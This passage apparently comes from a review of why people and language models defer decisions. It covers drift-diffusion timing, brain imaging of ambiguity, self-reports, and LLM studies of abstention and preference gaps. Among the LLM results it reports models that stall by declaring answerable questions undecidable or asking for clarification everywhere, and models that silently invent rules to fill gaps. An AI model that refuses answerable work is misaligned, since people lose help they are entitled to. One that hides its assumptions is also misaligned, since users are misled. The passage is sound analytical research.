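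The Maastricht design could measure deferral if people could pay 20 cents before each choice to see the complete lottery. People who didn't know the odds and people who didn't know all the outcomes might both pay, because both would learn something useful, so payment alone wouldn't separate them. The experimenters could then offer a contingent plan as a free alternative, such as "take the lottery if it pays at least €7 on average". This should satisfy people who lacked only the odds. If the outcomes were sums of money, it should also satisfy most of those who lacked some outcomes, because an average covers amounts they haven't thought of. If the hidden prizes were more like the Twix, some people might turn down the plan and keep paying, since they couldn't say in advance what such a prize would be worth to them.

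## Can response times, brain activity or self-reports reveal the cause?

Suppose the recruiter makes the offer in person. Mara looks at the two contracts for a long time before asking for a week, and when the recruiter asks why, she says she isn't sure. A record of her choices would leave out two pieces of evidence, her pause and her answer.

### How long a choice takes

Psychologists often model a choice as a running tally of evidence. In the standard version, the drift-diffusion model, the tally starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at an average speed v, which is higher when the options differ more in value. Random noise of size σ pushes it up and down along the way. The agent picks B if the tally reaches a threshold a, and picks A if it reaches −a. If v is above zero, the average time to a decision is (a/v) × tanh(av/σ²), and the chance of picking the better option is 1/(1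 + exp(−2av/σ²)). For a tie, the average time is a²/σ². With a = 2 and σ = 1, for example:

| Drift v | Chance of picking the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | No better option | 4.0 seconds |
| 0.5 | 88% | 3.0 seconds |
| 1 | 98% | 1.9 seconds |

Choices therefore take longer as the options get closer in value. *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024) reports this pattern in an experiment on altruism, where people took longest when the model predicted that they would be indifferent.

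Response times can also correct a mistake we would make by looking only at choices. Suppose Mara has lunch at café X on 60 days and at café Y on 40. She might still like Y better on average. If X was worth £1 more to her than Y on each of the 60 days, and Y was worth £3 more than X on each of the 40, then Y was worth 60p a day more to her on average over the 100 days.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows how to rule this out. An observer counts how many times Mara has picked each café within one second, within two seconds, and so on. If X is level or ahead at every count, it is at least as good as Y for her on average, because her quickest choices come from the days when the difference felt largest. If X is never behind, then differences above £2, or any other amount, favour X at least as often as Y, so the days that favour Y can't outweigh the days that favour X.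 In the example, Y is ahead early on, with 40 quick choices, so the observer can't conclude that Mara prefers X.

The method assumes that larger differences lead to faster choices, and its only assumption about the noise is that it averages out to zero. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that standard drift-diffusion models always produce data that meet their condition. With enough repeated choices, response times can therefore help separate a near-tie from a clear preference. But the method gives every option a utility, so it assumes complete preferences. One long pause is also much weaker evidence than 100 lunch choices, because the recruiter doesn't know how quickly Mara usually decides.

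### Does being torn slow people down?

Tversky and Shafir (1992), in *Choice under Conflict*, found that adding or improving options could make people more likely to put off a decision, which they explained by conflict between the options. *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (2020) models this idea. In the model, an agent takes a lone option immediately, but with two or more it sometimes defers, as Schelling did with the encyclopedias, because it may not find a best one reasonably quickly.

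However, an agent with complete preferences can behave in the same way. In *The dynamics of deferred decision*, Bhatia and Mullett (2016) add a time limit to a model of accumulating evidence. If the evidence hasn't reached a threshold by then, the agent defers. With the numbers in the table, a limit of three seconds would interrupt many more ties than easy choices. To test the model, Bhatia and Mullett had people choose between films, sometimes with the option of deferring. People deferred more often when the model predicted slower accumulation. According to Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait*, someone who hadn't chosen after 3.5 seconds would, on average, probably not choose at all.

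A slow deferral therefore fits both a near-tie and an inability to compare. Being torn may not even slow people down. Suppose Mara's attention moves back and forth between pay, which favours A, and the city, which favours B. If the two balance on average, v is zero, but her tally swings more widely than it would for two similar jobs, so σ is larger. Doubling σ cuts the average time from four seconds to one, so she would choose quickly and might choose differently the next day. If torn people are slow, there must be another reason, perhaps that they set a higher threshold for important decisions or refuse to trade one consideration against the other. Someone who already knows that more thought won't help may defer at once.

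The gift-card experiment provides some indirect evidence. Gerasimou found that slower subjects chose less consistently, with a correlation of 0.41 between average response time and inconsistency. Less consistent subjects also tended to select more items from each menu. The less consistent subjects may have lacked clear preferences and had second thoughts, or the slower subjects may have had lower cognitive ability, which the experiment didn't measure. A more direct test would compare how long each person spends on menus where she selects two pairs and on menus where she pays to defer.

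Response time is also an unreliable sign of whether unknown odds are the problem. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (Pushkarskaya, Smithson and colleagues, 2015) found that 32 people took longer over gambles with unknown odds than over those with known odds. *Neural Correlates of Uncertainty Processing During Decision-Making* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference among 80 students.

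### Scanning people who face unknown odds

Both of those experiments used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of activity in each part of the brain. Hsu, Bhatt and colleagues (2005), in *Neural Systems Responding to Degrees of Uncertainty in Human Decision-Making*, scanned 16 students at Caltech. As choices became more ambiguous, activity rose in the amygdala, which helps process emotion, and in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes. It fell in the striatum, a region involved in reward.

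*Neural signatures of economic preferences for risk and ambiguity* (Huettel, Stowe and colleagues, 2006) examined differences between people. *Coding of level of ambiguity within neural systems mediating choice* (Lopez-Paniagua and Seger, 2013) summarises the results. Known and unknown odds activated many of the same regions, but activity in part of the prefrontal cortex varied with people's attitudes to ambiguity, while activity in parietal regions, towards the back of the brain, varied with their attitudes to known risks. Pushkarskaya and colleagues also found a link between prefrontal activity and ambiguity aversion.

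Other findings have been harder to reproduce. *Better the devil you know than the devil you don't* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combined 69 imaging studies of known odds with 31 of unknown odds. A scan can't show whether a brain region is necessary for a decision, so *The Functional Roles of the Amygdala and Prefrontal Cortex in Processing Uncertainty* (FeldmanHall, Glimcher and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 patients with brain damage to 40 healthy people.

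| Region | Evidence of a special role in ambiguity | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | More active in Hsu and colleagues and in Pushkarskaya and colleagues | No overall difference in Cai and colleagues; damage did not change gambling in FeldmanHall and colleagues |
| Inferior parietal lobe | Specific to ambiguity in Wu and colleagues | More active for known odds in Cai and colleagues |
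| Right insula | Additional activity for ambiguity in Wu and colleagues | More active for known odds in Cai and colleagues |
| Striatum | Less active in Hsu and colleagues and, in one part, in Cai and colleagues | No link with the level of ambiguity in Pushkarskaya and colleagues |

The patients with amygdala damage had it on only one side, so the other side may have compensated. But patients who had lost more of the lateral prefrontal cortex took more gambles with known odds, and there was weaker evidence that they also took more with unknown odds. That region therefore seems to make people cautious about uncertainty in general.

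Even a reliable result would not let the recruiter diagnose Mara from a scan, because activity in a brain region identifies a cause only if the other possible causes don't produce it. Wu and colleagues found that the anterior insula responds to both known and unknown odds. Suppose it is active in 80% of decisions with unknown odds and 60% of decisions with known odds, and the two kinds are equally common. Seeing activity there would raise the probability that the odds are unknown only from 50% to 57%. Ambrase, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Distinct neural networks of task engagement and choice response*, likewise found that both kinds of decision engage networks that direct attention. A near-tie or a painful comparison may well demand attention too.

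The experiments also compare ambiguity with known risk, not with indifference or incomplete preferences, which are rival explanations for Mara's delay. To separate these causes, researchers would have to scan the same people facing ties, options they can't compare and unknown odds, and let them postpone a choice. In the experiments by Pushkarskaya, Cai and FeldmanHall and their colleagues, people could only gamble or take a sure sum.

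### Disagreeing sources and hidden outcomes

Pushkarskaya and colleagues compared two reasons for not knowing the odds. People could take $3 or try to win $10 by guessing which of three types of card they would draw from a deck of 100. They knew the number of cards of the first type. For the other two types, they might learn only that there were six cards in total, or see two conflicting reports, one listing two and four cards and the other four and two.

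Participants bet on the second or third type 8.6 times out of 32 when they knew only the total, compared with 4.4 times when the reports conflicted and 5.4 times when they knew the numbers. The worst-case rule implies the opposite order for the two uncertain decks, because both reports guarantee at least two cards of the type someone picks, while if she knows only the total, there might be almost none. Attitudes to the two kinds of uncertainty were not significantly correlated across people. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex fell as more cards had unknown types, and activity in part of the striatum rose as more cards were in dispute. Pushkarskaya and colleagues say that the result needs replication. If it holds up, it separates disagreement between sources from vague information, both of which a recruiter might otherwise put down to "unknown odds".

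They distinguish conflict between sources from being torn between options. Two sources may disagree about B's bonus even if Mara has no trouble weighing pay against the city. More thought can't settle a disagreement between sources, which may be why response times did not rise with the amount of conflict.

The same scanning sessions included lotteries whose possible outcomes people did not know, which the researchers analysed separately. Ambiguity activated the left insula, while unknown outcomes activated the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the parietal and orbitofrontal cortex. This may be the closest that imaging has come to a sign of introspective unawareness. But the experimenters had told people that they lacked information, so the scans can't show how the brain responds when someone suspects this unprompted. The anterior cingulate cortex also responds when people struggle to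 choose between competing responses, so activity there could equally mean that Mara was torn between her options.

Sweating distinguishes known from unknown odds somewhat more clearly. FeldmanHall and colleagues measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises with emotional arousal. When healthy people had a known chance of only 25% of winning, higher arousal went with taking the safe $5, but under low or medium ambiguity it went with taking the gamble. But this pattern emerges over many trials and doesn't show why somebody turned down a particular offer.

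### What people say about their own uncertainty

Asking people how sure they are is cheaper than measuring their brain activity. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) study people's uncertainty about which decision would be best for them. For example, someone may know that a lottery offers a 30% chance of $150 and still not know how much she would pay for it.

As Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich (2026) describe the model, people who are unsure of their reasoning put more weight on a mental default. Suppose that with perfect reasoning Mara would value the lottery at $45, or at $105 if the chance of winning were 70%. If she gives a quarter of the weight to a default of $75, her answers become $52.50 and $97.50. She responds less to the change in probability, as the more uncertain people in Enke and Graeber's experiments did.

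An earlier version of the paper reports this with both known and unknown odds, so Enke and Graeber's measure doesn't separate ambiguity from difficulty with the decision itself. It doesn't separate a near-tie from an inability to compare either, because Mara could say "I'm not sure which is best" in both cases. A second question, about what a wrong choice would cost her, should help. If she understands her own situation and answers honestly, the definitions imply roughly these answers:

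| Why she waits | Does she know which job is better for her? | Could choosing wrongly cost her much? |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Yes, they are equal | No |
| Near-tie | Perhaps not | No |
| Cannot weigh pay against the city | No | She can't say |
| Unknown odds, worst-case rule | Yes, A | Yes, if B would have paid the bonus |
| Unknown odds, unanimity rule | No | Yes, either way |
| Suspects a missing option | Yes, B | Yes, if there is something better |

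People can make at least some of these distinctions. In the word-of-the-day experiment, the answers "the same" and "don't know" helped distinguish indifference from an inability to compare, but they didn't help distinguish unsettled tastes from unsettled beliefs.

No measure specific to introspective unawareness seems to exist, whether based on response times, brain activity or self-reports. The recruiter could ask Mara what is holding her up and note whether she brings up missing options herself, since asking about them directly might plant the suspicion that there are some. If she says, "I keep wondering what else is out there", she may suspect that there are kinds of work she has never thought of, or she may just want to see next month's vacancies for jobs like the one she has. The recruiter can then ask whether she has any particular jobs in mind, without planting the suspicion, because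 she has already raised the possibility of other options. If she never mentions missing options, the recruiter learns little, because she may have the suspicion without thinking it worth saying.

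## What does a language model's behaviour reveal about why it hesitates?

Suppose Mara pastes both contracts into a chatbot and tells it to pick a job for her. It replies that the choice depends on what matters most to her. It may say this because nothing in the contracts settles the question. Or it might give the same reply to anyone who asks about careers, because its training rewarded cautious answers.

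A language model is in one way easier to study than Mara. The recruiter has only one chance to ask her about an event she has overlooked, because the question brings it to her mind. An experimenter can give a model the same choice hundreds of times, each in a new session with no memory of the others, and mention the event in half of them.

### Recognising a gap, declining and asking

A model may recognise that a question has no settled answer and answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, put 1,000 questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More than half of the questions had several reasonable readings, such as "Who was the president?", which doesn't give a year. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. But when asked to answer the questions, the models typically did so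 more than 95% of the time. They almost never refused, and even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

A direct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model saw only one reading. But the models may have recognised less ambiguity than these figures suggest. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success probably came from readily saying "ambiguous" once somebody had raised the possibility. The answering task also told them to answer directly, which would discourage clarifying questions.

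Researchers don't always separate declining from hedging. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) count an approximate answer with a disclaimer as an abstention. By that standard, a chatbot that picks job B and adds a warning that its knowledge is limited has abstained, even though it chose B. The paper's title also indicates that changing what training rewards can change how a model responds to an incomplete request.

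Asking often is no better as a sign of what is wrong. An agent that questions every instruction would catch all the vague ones, but we couldn't use its questions to tell which those were. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models prompted to ask for clarification either did so on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with a reward that depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that asked before answering 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask in 84% of all cases, vague and clear. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed considerably in how often they were right.

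### Gaps in someone else's preferences

In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models lists of what imaginary agents prefer and asked questions about them. Each model received 30 questions that had an answer and 30 matching questions that did not. The models were GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight OSS-120B.

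One type of question asks which of two bundles an agent prefers. Suppose a diner ranks pizza first, sushi second, burgers third and curry fourth. Pizza and burgers should be better than sushi and curry, because pizza beats sushi and burgers beat curry. But the ranking doesn't settle whether pizza and curry are better than sushi and burgers. The models got almost all of the settled comparisons right. When a comparison was unsettled, no model acknowledged this more than 20% of the time, whichever kind of list it saw. At least 80% of the time, the models picked the bundle containing the highest-ranked item, although nobody had given them that rule. They did so even when that bundle held one item and the other held about 20, and they seldom mentioned making an assumption.

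A model can therefore answer promptly where a person might hesitate, by filling the gap with a rule. Random noise doesn't explain this behaviour. When Hosseini and colleagues reran 60 unsettled comparisons on Claude and OSS-120B with the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, set to zero, neither model ever answered that it couldn't tell. When models could write and run code, they wrote the rule into their programs.

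In a test, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B flagged a problem in 33% to 53% of questions about an item missing from the list, but in no more than 2% of unsettled bundle comparisons. A missing item is easy to spot, while seeing that two bundles are incomparable takes a step of reasoning, so the difference may only reflect how easy each gap is to find.

Ties produced a third pattern. If burgers and curry tie for third place, it is unclear from the list whether curry is in the diner's top three. When such a question offered "uncertain" as an answer, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and Gemini never did. When the only options were yes and no, all four models nearly always answered yes.

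Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models 150 separate comparisons among 100 items. To work out whether item *a* beats item *b*, a model has to find a chain, such as *a* beats *c*, *c* beats *d* and *d* beats *b*. If no chain runs in either direction, the pair is unranked. The table shows how often each model was right, with and without "not enough information to decide" among the possible answers.

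| Model | Unranked pair, free answer | Unranked pair, option offered | Ranked pair, free answer | Ranked pair, option offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Without the option, Claude always committed to an answer when the pair was unranked, usually by checking which item won more of its other comparisons. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B made the opposite mistake: they stopped searching too soon and declared ranked pairs incomparable.

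The same reply therefore means different things from different models, depending on how often each one hesitates when there is an answer. Suppose half of the pairs are unranked, the list of answers includes "not enough information", and a model's only error on ranked pairs is to choose that option. If Gemini chooses it, the pair is almost certainly unranked. If Claude does, the probability is only about 60%, and for GPT-5.2 it is 53%, barely above the 50% that holds before the model replies.

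Another experiment comes closest to testing for a missing option. The models had to identify which matching between two groups met a strict standard of stability. One such standard was that no two members would both be at least as happy with each other as with their assigned partners. The list could include "none of the above". No model chose this when a correct matching was on the list. When no correct matching existed, three models chose it between 56% and 61% of the time, and Claude chose it 3% of the time. But a model can check each candidate against a stated standard without suspecting that there is something it hasn't thought of. The list also wasn't missing a correct matching, since none existed.

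All of this tests how models reason about preferences that someone else has stated. It doesn't show whether the models' own preferences have gaps. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, may find the chains that GPT-5.2 missed.

### Known and unknown urns

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked small open-weight models to make choices for themselves. In a version of Ellsberg's test, one urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, while the other held 50 balls in an unknown mix. The model won a prize, such as $30, if a red ball came out of the urn it chose. Most of the models picked the urn with the known mix nearly every time, far more consistently than people do.

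The instruction-tuned version of Olmo3-7B largely chose between the urns according to the order in which they were listed. Because the researchers had randomised that order, its choices split about evenly, as they would if it were indifferent.

The other models' choices don't prove ambiguity aversion either, because in the test as described only red pays. A model that gave red a 49% chance in the unknown urn would value that bet at $14.70 and the known one at $15. If it reliably picks the higher value, it will choose the known urn every time because of a 30-cent difference. Ellsberg's argument also depends on a bet on black, where this model should switch to the unknown urn and an ambiguity-averse model should stay with the known one.

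Raising the prize in the unknown urn would show how strong the preference is. At $31, the model with the 49% estimate switches to that urn, because the bet is now worth $15.19. An agent that follows the worst-case rule and considers every chance of winning from 20% to 80% keeps choosing the known urn until the prize in the unknown one exceeds $75. The models had to choose exactly one urn, so the test couldn't show whether any of them would rather have waited.

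Tak and colleagues then tried to change the models' choices with sadness, which earlier studies had found makes people less averse to ambiguity. They used prompts telling the model to simulate sadness, and steering, which adds a pattern associated with an emotion to the model's internal activity while it runs. In Qwen3-4B, the prompt made the model choose the known urn slightly more often, the reverse of the human pattern. Steering made it choose the known urn less often, especially when the prize was large. Steering shifted choices in the same direction in the version of Olmo3-7B that reasons before it answers, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically.

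If the models had chosen the known urn only because they calculated that it was better, there would be no obvious reason for sadness to affect their choice. But the steering results don't show that the models had been avoiding unknown odds as such, because the added pattern could have changed their estimate of the chance of drawing red or made them less sensitive to the difference between the urns.

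### Is the caution copied?

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks and papers, so a model may have learned from its training text that people choose the urn whose mix of colours is known. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), twelve older models answered classic questions from psychology. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences but more rational answers to questions about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the human-like preferences. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational.

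Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested directly whether models copy people's reported preferences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, of exactly equal value. In some sessions they added that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, which suggests that people like Tenits better. In others they said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't suggest this, since 12 is more than 11. Both statements made the models more willing to take a sure payment in Tenits, by about the same amount. The models also copied reported attitudes to losses as closely from an experiment with 43 people as from one with 10,583.

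Yechiam and Tarabeih then showed the models summaries of research that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times the weight of gains after a summary reporting a strong bias, and 1.04 times after one reporting almost none. However, the models had instructions to answer using only the information provided, which encourages copying. The currency experiments had no such instruction, so they are better evidence.

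None of these experiments involved unknown odds, and they show models copying what is in the prompt, not what was in their training text. Still, they make copying a serious rival explanation for the urn results. A bonus may not rule it out, because both copying and real ambiguity aversion should become less common when they cost enough. Models followed people's taste in currencies in 37.5% of sessions when doing so cost nothing, but in only 17% when it halved the expected payment.

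A better test would replace the urns with two suppliers, one known to deliver half of its orders on time and one with no record. The experimenter could offer a prize first if the chosen supplier delivers on time, and then if it delivers late. If the model avoids the unknown supplier in both cases, its caution at least extends beyond the textbook example. The experimenter could then add a sentence saying that most people prefer the supplier with no record. If that sentence alone reverses the choice, the model is probably following reports of what people do.

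A model that learned its caution from text may still be ambiguity averse in the economists' sense, which depends on what an agent prefers, not why. But copied caution may disappear in unfamiliar settings, so the model's choices in an urn experiment are a poor guide to how it will treat Mara's bonus.

### Changing the cause and keeping the task

To find out why a model hesitates, researchers would ideally change one cause at a time and keep everything else the same. Several studies do this in part. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) built pairs of questions from shared templates, mainly to study the models' internal workings. One set pairs an ambiguous question, such as "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?", with a version that adds "2006" to specify which film is meant. Another pairs a question about a novel that doesn't exist, "Who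 wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?", with one about *Pride and Prejudice*. A third pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. Each pair isolates one cause well, but the three sets come from different collections of questions, so a difference between the sets in how often a model declines may reflect the subject matter as well as the cause.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and kept each task the same while making its goal, context or constraints either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees, for a total of 20,160 runs.

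Agents rarely asked about unclear constraints. When the constraints were missing, they finished 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but every finished run broke a rule they hadn't been told. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' requests for clarification would have raised the success rate by 24 percentage points when the goal was missing, but by only 3 when the constraints were missing. Agents can detect a missing goal, but a task with a missing constraint may look complete to them, as it would to a naively unaware person.

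The harness affected how often agents asked for clarification more than the model did. In one harness, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. An observer who didn't know about the harness could easily mistake its effect for a difference in how well the models recognise gaps in their instructions.

In all of these versions, the user has left something unsaid, and none involves two nearly equal options or a conflict between values. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) come closer to those causes. They asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney and offered a way not to choose. In some versions, the model could flip a coin. In others, it could say that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that the two were too similar, or that it needed more information. Saying the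 patients are too similar fits a near-tie fairly well, and asking for more information fits missing knowledge fairly well.

The models rarely used any of these options, although people facing the same kind of choice often flipped the coin. The wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash declined to choose. But each wording offered only one reason for not choosing, so a model could not pick the reason that fitted best.

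Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. None of the models had expressed indecision before the training, and all of them did afterwards, but they had not learned when people are undecided. More than 60% of their indecisive answers were for cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the prompts described the patients without identifying the person whose decision the model had to predict.

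### Turning the tests into prompts

The default swap, in which the agent starts with $5 in one version and with the ticket in the other, needs more care with a model than with a person. If both versions list the current holding first, a model that always picks the first option will look as though it is sticking to its default. The experimenter needs four prompts:

| Prompt | Dislikes unknown odds | Keeps its default | Picks the first option |
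|---|---|---|---|
| Holds cash, cash listed first | Cash | Cash | Cash |
| Holds cash, ticket listed first | Cash | Cash | Ticket |
| Holds ticket, cash listed first | Cash | Ticket | Cash |
| Holds ticket, ticket listed first | Cash | Ticket | Ticket |

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that nearly all of the open-weight models it tested favoured the first option to some degree, and that models don't necessarily treat two identical portfolios alike. It also reports almost perfectly complete preferences in most models, but the models gave each choice as a single token, a small unit of text, which left little room to express hesitation. Tak and colleagues, by contrast, count a choice that changes with the order of the options as a violation of completeness, although the model may have no trouble comparing the options and simply favour one position.

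A small bonus can also mislead because a model that picks job A both before and after B's pay rises by £50 may be following a rule that puts something else ahead of pay. Both DeepSeek models in the kidney study favoured the younger patient regardless of either patient's health or drinking habits. No improvement in the older patient's health would have changed their answer, even though they had no difficulty comparing the patients. The bonus is informative only if the model declined to choose, or switched between the options, before the experimenter added it.

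A model may switch between options for several reasons. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, analyses choices with a standard formula in which the odds of choosing option *r* over option *s* are exp(α(η_r − η_s)), where η is an option's expected utility and α measures how closely choices follow expected utility. If a model picks B over A in 60% of sessions, α(η_B − η_A) is about 0.4. The options might differ by 0.1 with α at 4, or by 1 with α at 0.4. The 60% rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the options are close in expected utility or the model follows expected utility only loosely. Choices between options with a known gap in value, such as the same job with and without an extra £50, help to show which. But the formula assigns every option a number, so it cannot represent incomparable options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language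 model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model might also switch because its choices draw on more than one ranking.

Adding a way to defer can create the hesitation the experimenter wants to measure, as it did when Claude started to call ranked pairs undecidable. Every test therefore needs control questions in which one option is plainly better. If the model defers on those too, its training or the wording is a more likely cause than the options. Penalising deferral is also harder with a model than with a student who stands to lose £1. The penalty can be hypothetical, or the experimenter can make it real within a task, for example by limiting the number of questions an agent may ask.

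An experiment could test all the causes with one errand, such as buying a laptop for someone who cares about weight and battery life. In the control, one laptop is better on both counts. In the near-tie version, the two laptops differ only by £1 in price. To test for an inability to compare, one laptop is lighter and the other lasts longer, and the buyer hasn't said which matters more. To test for unknown odds, one laptop comes with a rebate that the shop may or may not pay. To test for a missing option, the page shows two laptops and a note that some results failed to load. The prompts would otherwise be identical, and each version would be run with the laptops in both orders. The agent could buy, ask one question or stop. As with Mara's questions to B, what the agent asks may point to the cause. But an agent that asks "Could you tell me more about your needs?" in every version, including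 the control, has probably learned to ask that question whatever is on the page.

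## Can the inside of a trained model reveal why it hesitates?

When the laptop agent asks "Could you tell me more about your needs?" no matter what is on the page, its words don't help us find out why it hesitates. Researchers who have the model's files can also record the numbers it computes before it asks. They can use those numbers to identify the cause only if the numbers differ between causes, and a common way of training models on human choices does little to make them differ.

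### Does training leave a difference to find?

Developers often show people two options at a time, with no way to answer "neither", and record which one they pick. They then fit a formula that gives each option x a score V(x) and treats every choice as a noisy comparison of two scores. The Bradley–Terry model, a popular version, is the same formula that Helzner uses, with scores in place of expected utilities. The probability it gives to each choice depends only on the difference between the two scores.

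Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, set such formulas beside a model of a person with several priorities. Let s⁺ be the weighted evidence for x from every priority that favours it, and s⁻ the weighted evidence for y. Two quantities then describe the person's state:

- r = s⁺ + s⁻ is the total strength of the reasons on both sides.
- κ = s⁺ − s⁻ is how far the reasons lean towards x.

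She is indifferent if r is below a threshold. She is in conflict if r reaches that threshold but the absolute value of κ is less than a set fraction of r. Flanigan and Si prove that the standard formulas are a special case of their model, in which both thresholds are zero and each decision can be scored on each priority without reference to other decisions. Indifference and conflict are then no longer separate states, only noise around a score difference.

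Here are two pairs of laptops, with both thresholds set at 0.25:

| Pair | s⁺ | s⁻ | r | κ | Forced choice | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical except for the box | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50/50 | Indifferent |
| One much lighter, the other with much longer battery life | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 50/50 | In conflict |

A system that learns to match the forced choices has the same target for both pairs, but it may process them differently. For the second pair, it may represent that one laptop is lighter and the other lasts longer before these advantages cancel to zero, and a researcher might find traces of both. A language model has also been trained on plenty of text by people who felt torn. So training on forced choices doesn't erase the distinction between the pairs, but it doesn't reward the model for keeping it either.

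Forced choices can also teach a system preferences that nobody has. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, undecided people picked whichever candidate was most like themselves, and the learning system treated this as a real priority. Its decisions lost only 2.6% of the value at stake on average, but its worst decision lost 39% of the largest amount that could be at stake.

Letting simulated people report indecision also made learning faster. They compared candidates on five features, and the system chose questions to learn as much as possible about the weight of each feature. With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the estimated weights after 100 questions was 0.16 if people had to choose and 0.014 if they could say they were undecided. If the system discarded the questions on which people were undecided, the error was 0.34. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the reasons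 are weak or nearly balanced, which rules out many possible weights.

However, a general "undecided" button worked almost as well as separate buttons for indifference and conflict. A developer who adds the button to save time therefore has little incentive to record which of the two a person feels, though this would help explain a model's hesitation. The simulated people also reported their states accurately apart from some noise, whereas Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might press the button to avoid thinking.

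### A pattern for unfamiliar names

The internal evidence is better for missing knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside small open-weight models for a sign that a model doesn't recognise a name. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites such a list as a sum of a few patterns drawn from a large stock, and people can often tell what a pattern stands for. The method has five steps:

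1. Ask the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Count a name as known if the model gets at least two facts right and as unknown if it gets them all wrong, and drop the rest.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each name, and rewrite them with the sparse autoencoder.
3. For each pattern, subtract the share of known names on which it is active from the share of unknown names on which it is active. A high score marks a pattern for unknown names, and the reverse subtraction finds patterns for known ones.
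4. Keep the pattern whose lowest score across the four kinds of name is highest, so that it works for films as well as for players.
5. Add that pattern to the activations while the model answers questions, or stop the model from producing it, and see whether the answers change.

The pattern for unknown names responded to a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". When Ferrando and colleagues added this pattern to Gemma 2 2B, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding it could also make the model decline a question about a famous player. When they altered the model so it could no longer produce the pattern, it declined far less often. Adding the pattern for known names had a smaller effect overall, but it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown.

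They also traced part of how the pattern leads to the refusal. Some components of the model normally retrieve facts about a name and move them to the point where the answer begins. The pattern for unknown names reduces these components' attention to the name, so fewer facts reach that point.

The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before it became a chat assistant, yet the patterns they found changed the chat version's refusals. Chat training therefore seems to have linked an existing signal to a new behaviour, declining. This gives some reason to hope that other differences survive training.

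The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and the added patterns were about twice as large as the model's normal activations, so the intervention was strong. The pattern also covers only one kind of ignorance. If Mara asks a chatbot about B's bonus, it may recognise B's name but know nothing about the odds.

### Vague question or missing knowledge?

To choose a remedy, we need to know which kind of uncertainty a model has. A vague question calls for clarification, and missing knowledge calls for a search. Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, try to separate these two from the randomness that a model adds when it picks its words. They change one thing at a time and measure how much the meaning of the answer varies:

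- For vague input, they ask the question in five different wordings.
- For missing knowledge, they ask five copies of the model, each of which has had slightly different extra training.
- For randomness, they ask the same model the same question five times.

They then checked how well each measure predicted wrong answers to trivia questions. Each score below is the chance that a wrong answer shows more variation than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

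| What varies | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the question | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Copy of the model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Random choice of words | 0.73 | 0.64 |

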